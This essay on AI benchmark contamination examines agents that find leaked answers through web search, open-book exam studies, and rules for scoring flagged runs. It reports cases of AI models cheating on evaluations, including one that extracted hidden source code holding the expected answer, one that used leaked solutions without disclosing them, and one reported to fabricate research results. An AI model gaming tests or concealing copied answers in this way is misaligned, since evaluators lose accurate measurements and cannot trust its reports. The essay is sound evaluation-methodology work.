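Suppose two agents can each answer 60% of a 200-question benchmark through honest research. Twenty of the questions, no harder than the rest, have answers on a website that only the first agent's search engine covers. If the first agent copies all 20 correctly and gets 60% of the other 180 right, it scores 128 out of 200, or 64%. The second scores 120, or 60%. The gap of four percentage points comes entirely from the difference in what their search engines cover.

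Agents differ in how often they retrieve pages that may contain answers. Gemini opened far more answer pages than Step Deep Research did on the same MedQA questions, and some companies' agents in the Scale AI study almost never retrieved a page from Hugging Face. A weaker search tool could protect an agent from contamination on these tests, but having one isn't good conduct.

Even when an agent could have answered without the page, as Gemini usually could, the evaluator often can't tell from that attempt whether the agent copied the correct answer or worked it out. Partial exposure can create the same uncertainty. Wang and colleagues argue that finding a question's wording without its answer can narrow an agent's search considerably, although their accuracy figures don't clearly show a benefit.

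Deliberately getting around a security barrier to read grading material is misconduct whether or not it raises the score.

### What happens when people take exams with reference works

Evaluators who allow search sometimes assume that an agent with access to sources is still taking the same test. Medical boards and schools have checked whether this is true for people. *Effect of access to an electronic medical resource on performance characteristics* (Lipner, Brossman and colleagues, 2017) reports the most rigorous of these studies. The American Board of Internal Medicine randomly assigned doctors to take an exam with or without the reference work UpToDate, and gave some doctors in each group extra time.

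Doctors spent 39% longer on each question with the reference than without it, an average of 110.3 seconds compared with 79.2. I.M. Matters' *'Open-book' format does not appear to affect MOC test performance* (2017) reports that the exam had 120 questions, that doctors consulted UpToDate on 45% of them, and that the extra time was 15 minutes. Only 54% of those who answered a survey afterwards said they had enough time to look things up.

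The exam separated strong candidates from weak ones at least as well when they could use the reference. Lipner and colleagues calculated each question's discrimination, which measures how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with a candidate's ability. It averaged 0.34 in the closed-book exam and 0.39 in the open-book one. The answers in both formats were also consistent with a single underlying ability, which suggests that the exam measured much the same thing with and without the reference.

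A reference work is probably most useful to someone who knows what to look for. Kuehn (2017), reporting on the open-book trial for Medscape, writes that more skilled doctors seemed to gain more from UpToDate than less skilled ones. ABIM expected the open-book format to have little effect on the pass rate. Lipner said the exam "did not become solely a measure of physicians' information retrieval skills".

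The trial has some weaknesses. The exam didn't count towards certification, so doctors may not have tried as hard as usual. ABIM's foundation funded the study, three of its four authors worked for ABIM, and the company behind UpToDate stood to become a supplier. ABIM had also announced its move to open-book exams before the results came out. ABIM says more than 4,000 doctors were in the first group to use the new format.

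Other studies found larger effects on scores. *Effects and Unforeseen Consequences of Accessing References* (2018) compares 546 doctors who took a subspecialty exam with or without reference material. After adjusting for earlier certification scores, the average was 534 with references and 473 without. Doctors with references were also about 13 times as likely to reach the end of a section with less than a minute left. If many of them ran short of time, their scores may partly reflect how quickly they could search. The study raises the possibility that references changed what the exam measured.

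Davies and colleagues studied conditions closer to those of a search agent, because their students could use the whole internet. Second-year medical students averaged 72.1% in the closed-book exam of 2019, and the next year's students averaged 85.7% in the open-book exam of 2020. The average rose from 73.0% to 88.7% on questions requiring only factual recall and from 70.4% to 84.4% on questions requiring understanding or application, although the researchers had predicted that the web would mainly help with recall.

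The 2020 open-book exam ranked students at least as consistently as the 2019 closed-book one. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently an exam's questions separate stronger students from weaker ones, was 0.94 in 2020 and 0.91 in 2019. But the two exams shared only 16 of their 128 questions, different students took them, and nobody supervised the students who took the open-book exam at home. Each student received the questions in a different order to discourage collusion, but that wouldn't have prevented all of it. The consistent ranking could partly reflect some students getting more help than others throughout the exam.

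Reviews of such studies do not find that open-book candidates always do better. *Comparing open-book and closed-book examinations* (Durning, Dong and colleagues, 2016) found that people tended to take longer with the book open but do better with it closed, particularly when they had prepared more for the closed-book exam. Differences in preparation can't explain a gap between an AI model's scores with and without search, because its parameters are the same in both cases. Durning and colleagues saw too little evidence to recommend using only one format and suggested combining them.

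Ahmed, Khayal and colleagues (2024), in *Evolving Assessment in Medical Education*, reviewed 13 publications, including the one by Durning and colleagues. They report that open-book exams took 10% to 60% longer and that some distinguished better between candidates. They wonder whether the reference material itself caused this or whether examiners wrote more demanding questions for open-book exams. Everyone in the ABIM trial took the same version of the exam, so harder questions can't explain the better discrimination there.

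Exam boards have also had to decide what a permitted "book" may contain. *Comparing open-book and closed-book exams in international literature in English assessments* (Walland, 2025) examines a Cambridge exam for students aged about 16. In the open-book version, students may bring a copy of the play they have studied, but only one without added notes. The questions and marking criteria are the same as in the closed-book version. But some published editions include notes or summaries, so students at different schools may have different help.

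In a sample of 34 essays on *Othello*, those from the open-book exam scored about one mark higher out of 25. They referred to the play slightly more often, but that difference could have been due to chance. Walland argues that whether an open book changes what an exam measures depends on the questions, the permitted materials and the time limit. Evaluators of AI agents also have to choose all three.

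None of these studies was designed to measure the effect of letting candidates find the exam's own answers. A leaked answer would probably have the opposite effect to UpToDate, because it helps only candidates who would otherwise have been wrong, and it gives them a full mark. If everyone finds the answer, the question no longer separates strong candidates from weak ones. If only some do, the question separates candidates by whether they found the page.

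The ABIM result also depends on time pressure. Lipner and colleagues limit their conclusion to timed exams, and a doctor with two minutes has to know roughly where to look. An agent can read dozens of pages in that time. Prior knowledge could therefore matter less for agents with generous search limits than it did for the doctors, although models with some prior knowledge of a BrowseComp answer still seemed to have an advantage.

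### What benchmark authors should state

The intent and work tests are usable only if benchmark developers say what their benchmark measures, and many don't do so clearly. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes benchmark documentation that doesn't state outright what is being measured and gives little question-by-question evidence to support how people interpret the scores. An outsider who had each model's result on each question, rather than only a total score, could check whether a gain from search was concentrated on questions with leaked answers.

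Bean and colleagues turned their review into a checklist for authors. They advise defining the ability being tested precisely, stating which aspects have been left out, and measuring its components separately. If a benchmark requires knowledge it isn't meant to measure, they recommend testing that knowledge directly and adjusting the scores. For BrowseComp, that would mean running the questions without search, as the LiveBrowseComp researchers did.

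The checklist's section on contamination mentions training data but not search, perhaps because the review covered only papers published up to 2024. Its advice about calculators is a better guide to search tools. GSM8K tests reasoning with school mathematics problems, and its developers gave their own model a calculator so that arithmetic slips would not obscure the result. Bean and colleagues would have preferred the benchmark itself to handle the arithmetic, so that scores would not depend on each evaluator's setup. SWE-bench Verified had a similar problem when some evaluators ran it with internet access and others without.

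*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, recommends that authors state four things before they treat a difference in scores as a difference in ability: how the score should be interpreted, what population it applies to, how to run the test, and what decision the score should inform. An evaluator using Cybench could state that the score estimates how well current AI agents solve challenges whose solutions they haven't seen, that agents may read software manuals but not write-ups, and that the result will help a government decide which models need further security testing. A reviewer who found a write-up in a transcript would then know that the answer should not count.

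The survey also warns that a test can give the same score every time and still measure the wrong thing. If an agent finds the same leaked page on every run, repeating the benchmark makes the score look more dependable without making it more valid.

Claims about what a benchmark measures can be wrong, and two recent studies look for ways to check them. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies two ideas from the social sciences to 56 benchmarks. Tests of the same ability should agree with one another (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should agree less (discriminant validity). One of its methods combines the results of two benchmarks said to measure the same concept and checks whether a single shared ability predicts models' answers better than separate abilities do.

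BrowseComp ranks models in a similar order to LiveBrowseComp's new questions, which gives it some convergent validity. For discriminant validity, its scores must also differ enough from scores on tests of memorised knowledge. It is far from certain that they do, because some models answered many of its questions without searching.

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examines HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests that models should refuse. If the scores reflect only a tendency to refuse, one underlying dimension should explain which requests each model refuses, and the company that built the model should make no difference. A comparable check for search benchmarks would test whether equally skilled agents score the same when only one agent's search engine covers sites with leaked answers.

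CAISI has also begun to ask for this kind of documentation. According to the news site ExecutiveGov, CAISI urges organisations in its draft guidance to record what each benchmark measures and whether that is what they want to know or only a proxy for it. CAISI treats allowing internet access as an especially consequential choice because access can introduce contamination.

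## How to score and report results when some answers were found online

An evaluator who decides not to count an answer found online still has to choose a score for that question. This choice can change the total score by more than the usual margin of error.

Suppose a test of web research has 1,000 questions, and a model answers 400 correctly closed-book and 650 open-book. A reviewer marks 60 of the open-book attempts as flagged runs, meaning that the agent appears to have used an answer in a way the evaluator did not intend. In each of these, the agent had opened a web page that lists the test's questions and answers. It got 57 of those 60 questions right, and 593 of the other 940.

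### Four ways to count the flagged runs

The evaluator can count every answer, mark the flagged runs wrong, drop the 60 questions, or run them again with the page blocked. Suppose the agent gets 30 of the 60 right in the rerun. Every rule keeps the 593 correct answers from the other questions, so the scores differ only in how much credit they give for the 60:

| Rule | Calculation | Score | Correct answers credited for the 60 |
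|---|---|---|---|
| Count everything | 650 ÷ 1,000 | 65.0% | 57 |
| Mark flagged runs wrong | 593 ÷ 1,000 | 59.3% | 0 |
| Drop the flagged questions | 593 ÷ 940 | 63.1% | About 38, in effect |
| Rerun with the page blocked | (593 + 30) ÷ 1,000 | 62.3% | 30 |

The highest and lowest scores are 5.7 points apart. The margin of error for a score near 60% on 1,000 questions is about plus or minus 3 points.

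A score that counts every correct answer, including those found online, accurately measures how often the agent answered these questions with the web as it was that day. It is probably too high as an estimate for questions that nobody has posted, because the agent would have found fewer than 57 of the 60 answers by itself.

Counting flagged runs as wrong gives the share of questions the agent got right without a known leak. This usually underestimates its ability, because it counts all 60 flagged questions as failures, including any the agent could have answered without the leak. The model answered 40% of the whole test from memory, so if the 60 are typical, it could have answered about 24 of them that way.

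Marking these runs wrong makes more sense if the instructions banned copied answers, since an agent that breaks the rules has failed the task. Where rule-breaking is common, CAISI suggests adding a model to the scoring system that checks each attempt and automatically fails any that break the rules. But marking runs wrong also gives evaluators an incentive not to look for violations, because finding them lowers the score. If the reviewer had caught only half of the 60, the score would be about 62% instead of 59.3%.

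Dropping the 60 questions gives the agent's accuracy on the questions where the reviewer saw no leak, which is 63.1%. As a score for the whole test, this is accurate only if the agent would also have got 63.1% of the dropped questions right without the leaks. It is too high if the dropped questions were harder than the rest, and too low if they were easier. An evaluator comparing two models should drop every question with a flagged run from either model, and calculate both models' scores and the closed-book score on the remaining questions.

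The rerun estimates what the agent would have scored if the page had not existed, which is usually closest to what the evaluator wants to know. The estimate will be too high if the agent finds another copy, and too low if the block also removes useful material. It is imprecise because chance could easily move the result on 60 questions by seven or eight answers, which is almost a point of the total score.

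A rerun can also give the agent an unfair second chance. An agent is more likely to come across the leak when its research is failing, because it keeps searching for longer. Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 hard questions on its own, and on the other 50 its research fails and it finds the leaked page. If it then solves 25 of those 50 flagged questions in the rerun, its score is 75%, although its true success rate is 50%. Running every question with the page blocked from the start avoids this problem but costs more.

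When Anthropic corrected its BrowseComp scores, it marked some flagged runs wrong and reran others. If an evaluator publishes the numbers of questions, correct answers, flagged runs and correct flagged runs, readers can calculate the score with flagged runs left as they are, marked wrong or excluded. Only a score that uses reruns requires more testing.

The apparent gain from search also depends on the scoring rule. It is 25.0 points if everything counts, 19.3 if flagged runs are marked wrong, and 22.3 after the rerun. All three figures come from subtracting a closed-book score, which has its own limits.

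### Leaks that the reviewer missed

The three corrected scores assume that the reviewer found every leak. The detector that Wang and colleagues used caught 83.3% of the leaks in a sample of Medbullets questions. If the reviewer in the invented test did equally well and all 60 flags were correct, the true number of leaks would be 60 ÷ 0.833, or about 72. The other 12 would be among the 940 questions the reviewer did not flag. If the agent got about 11 of those 12 right, marking those answers wrong too would lower the score from 59.3% to 58.2%.

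False alarms lower the estimated number of leaks. In general, the estimate is the number of flagged runs times the share of flags that are correct, divided by the share of leaks that the detector catches. If 95% of the flags were correct, the estimate would fall from 72 leaks to about 69.

Both estimates are very uncertain, because the 83.3% is based on at most twelve leaks. Even if the detector caught ten out of twelve, its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 52%, which would mean about 116 leaks in the invented test.

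Checking a few clean-looking transcripts would not rule out missed leaks. If 12 of the 940 contain one, a random sample of 100 has about a one in four chance of including none of those 12. CAISI also warns that spot checks may not catch infrequent behaviour.

CAISI instead began with deliberately "overzealous" reviewing models. They could flag any internet search, for instance, or any successful solution that differed from the official one. People then removed the false alarms and refined the instructions. CAISI kept the human verdicts to test later versions of the system against them.

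Disagreements between CAISI's reviewing models also helped it find unclear rules. A higher confidence threshold would produce fewer flagged runs from the same transcripts, so a count of flagged runs means little without the threshold.

### METR's three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The counting rule changed the result far more than in the invented test. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) defines the time horizon as how long people would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. It does not measure how long the agent runs.

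According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and an entire day. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model improved its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallowed. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. These shortcuts were not web searches, but METR still had to decide how to count them:

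| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The longest tasks in the test take a person about a day, so the two higher estimates are extrapolations far beyond them. 11,400 hours is more than five years of work at 2,000 hours a year.

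Discarding attempts has the same weakness as dropping questions in the invented test, but it matters more here because it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative. Closing the loopholes and rerunning the tasks would probably be more informative than any of the three figures, but METR would first have to find each loophole.

METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. Transformer reports that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. A reader who saw only "270 hours" would think the model was a huge advance. Reporting "11.3 hours" alone would not show how much that figure depended on the counting rule.

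METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. It adds that the prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect cheating rates. R&D World reports that OpenAI acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its system card.

### Scoring recall and search separately

Evaluators can also use one set of questions to test memory and another to test search. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google test suite that does this. Its Parametric part has 2,104 factual questions that models answer without tools. Its Search part has 1,884 questions, many of which require combining several facts. The other two parts test answers about images and about supplied documents. The overall score is the average of the four parts' scores.

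| Model | Parametric | Search | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 61.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% | 51.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% | 45.9 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 have almost the same overall score, but GPT-5 scores nearly 14 points higher on Search. GPT-5 mini has by far the lowest Parametric score in the table, yet it beats Gemini 2.5 Pro on Search. Someone choosing a model for an offline device and someone choosing one for web research could reasonably make opposite choices, and the overall score would not help either of them.

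To measure how much a model gains from search, an evaluator has to give it the same questions with and without search, as in the invented test. The two parts have different questions, so the 43-point difference between Claude 4.5 Opus's scores on them does not measure its gain from search.

A model can also get a low Parametric score because it often declines to answer. GPT-5 mini declined 67.6% of the Parametric questions and got about half of the rest right, while GPT-5 declined 13.3%. Cheng and colleagues therefore also report accuracy on the questions each model attempted.

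Models might also answer some questions in the Search part from memory, even though Cheng and colleagues removed those that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search. They decided against requiring facts that no model could have learned in training, because models' training data and cutoff dates differ.

The question selection may also have disadvantaged Google's models. For some of the Search questions, the developers discarded drafts that a Gemini model could answer using search. This could partly explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's weak result, although Gemini 3 Pro came first.

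About half of the questions are public and half are private, and the published scores average the two. Reporting a separate score for each half would help detect leaked answers. If agents did better on the public Search questions than on equally hard private ones, leaks would be a likely reason.

### What the companies report

Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports scores of 60.9% without tools and 65.0% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam. Anthropic took much the same precautions against copying as it had with Claude Mythos Preview, and the card includes the list of blocked websites. But the section on the exam omits the number of answers Anthropic marked wrong after reviewing the transcripts, so readers can't recalculate the score under another rule.

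Anthropic also let the agent open only addresses that had already appeared in its search results or on earlier pages. In internal testing, Anthropic had found that a model able to construct its own addresses could run code through outside web services and make arbitrary web requests. Another evaluator using the same blocklist without this restriction would be running a different test.

Reporting scores with and without tools shows where a newer model has improved. Fable 5.1 beat Claude Opus 5 by 4.3 points without tools, but by only 1.4 points when both models could search and run code.

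The same card shows why an evaluator can't rely on the agent's final message to reveal a copied answer. Anthropic gave models coding tasks whose solutions were in the files provided, such as in a newer release of the same software. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without disclosing it 70.1% of the time.

The table in OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra lists a score of 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, and no score without them. A general note says that each score is the best achieved at any effort level, and that OpenAI ran the tests in its research environment or through its developer interface, where prompts and tools may differ from those in its products. Neither the table nor the note mentions flagged runs for this exam.

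The post is more helpful about hacking tests. OpenAI built a second version of ExploitBench from software flaws of the previous three months, because earlier exposure to old flaws might have affected the original results. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original and 39.0% on the new version, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and 5.5%. The new flaws may be harder to exploit, so the lower scores don't by themselves measure contamination. But the new version is a better guide to how the models would handle a flaw with no published exploit.

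There is less to compare for Google. OpenAI's table has no score for Gemini 3.8 Flash on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, and the table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* has none for Gemini 4 Carbon. The FACTS paper specifies the search engine (Brave Search) and the model that judged the answers, but it describes a benchmark for many companies' models, not Google's tests of one product.

The Search scores in FACTS are the easiest of these open-book scores to compare, because every model received the same questions, search engine and description of the tool. Scores from one company's own tests are the next easiest, provided the setup has not changed. Fable 5.1's score on Humanity's Last Exam was 65.0% in Anthropic's September card and 65.6% in its table for Fable 5.2, so differences of less than a point mean little even between scores from the same company.

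Scores are much harder to compare when each company measured its own. Anthropic's newer table lists Fable 5.2 at 74.2% and GPT-6 Astra at 57.2%, the same figure OpenAI had published. Leaks on the scale that Han and colleagues found in 2025 could not explain the 17-point gap, but different tools and search limits might explain some of it.

Small score gaps are not enough to rank models. On BrowseComp, OpenAI lists 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 90.8% for Claude Opus 5. That difference is about nine questions, and Anthropic marked nine answers wrong in one run of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

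### What an adequate report contains

A report should begin by defining precisely what the test is meant to measure, as Bean and colleagues advise benchmark authors to do. It should then give the model's scores with and without search, so readers can see how much it could answer without the web. Han and colleagues made this comparison with agents to put bounds on how much retrieval contributed.

CAISI recommends that benchmark documentation specify which tools and internet access agents should have, and which rules the prompt should include. Evaluators can then follow the same specification, and other researchers can suggest changes when they find a loophole. A report should include the exact instructions because, as METR observed, their wording may change how often models cheat.

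For flagged runs, Han and colleagues want evaluators to describe their filters and review process, and to report the results after applying them. They recommend using several safeguards because no single list of web addresses will catch every copy. Besides blocking websites, evaluators can search the retrieved text for exact test questions and have models and people read the transcripts. CAISI also asks evaluators to share information about their review methods. METR's assessment is a good model for reporting scores because it gives the result under each scoring rule and explains which rule is standard.

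Han and colleagues recommend publishing transcripts where possible, as does CAISI. After people discovered that agents could find fixes in the code's history, outsiders could use the public records of SWE-bench attempts to assess how much this had affected the leaderboard.

A short report on the invented test could contain the following:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Construct | Finding and combining facts on the web, without using the test's own answers |
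| Both scores | 40.0% closed-book and 65.0% open-book, before correction |
| Tools and permitted sources | Search engine, page reader, search limit and list of blocked sites |
| Instructions | The full prompt, including any rule about copies of the test |
| Flagged runs | 60, of which 57 were correct |
| How the reviewer found them | Reviewing models, confidence threshold, human checks and estimated share of leaks caught |
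| Scoring rule | 62.3% after a rerun with the page blocked; 59.3% with flagged runs marked wrong; 63.1% with those questions dropped |
| Transcripts | All of them, or a representative sample |

Publishing transcripts can leak the questions, and often the answers, to agents that later search the web. Han and colleagues released their complete logs, but they hid the answer in an example in their paper and asked for several copies of Humanity's Last Exam to be removed or restricted. CAISI suggests publishing a representative subset of transcripts and keeping the other questions private. Publishing a random tenth of the invented test's transcripts would expose 100 questions and include about seven of the estimated 72 leaks.

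Commercial secrecy is harder to work around. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited reasoning under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions. But it says OpenAI could have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, so the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

When a company can't release transcripts, Han and colleagues suggest releasing summaries, and CAISI suggests at least publishing the test's configuration and review method. These are useful, but outsiders reading a company's summary are unlikely to find a leak that the company's own reviewers missed.

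Reviewing transcripts also takes a lot of time. At ten minutes each, a person could check the 60 flagged runs in ten hours, but reading the other 940 for missed leaks would take about 157 hours. Long agent transcripts would take much longer. CAISI therefore uses models to review transcripts, and asks benchmark developers to supply official solutions in a format those models can read. Developers could share the solutions only on request, so the files don't become another source of leaks.
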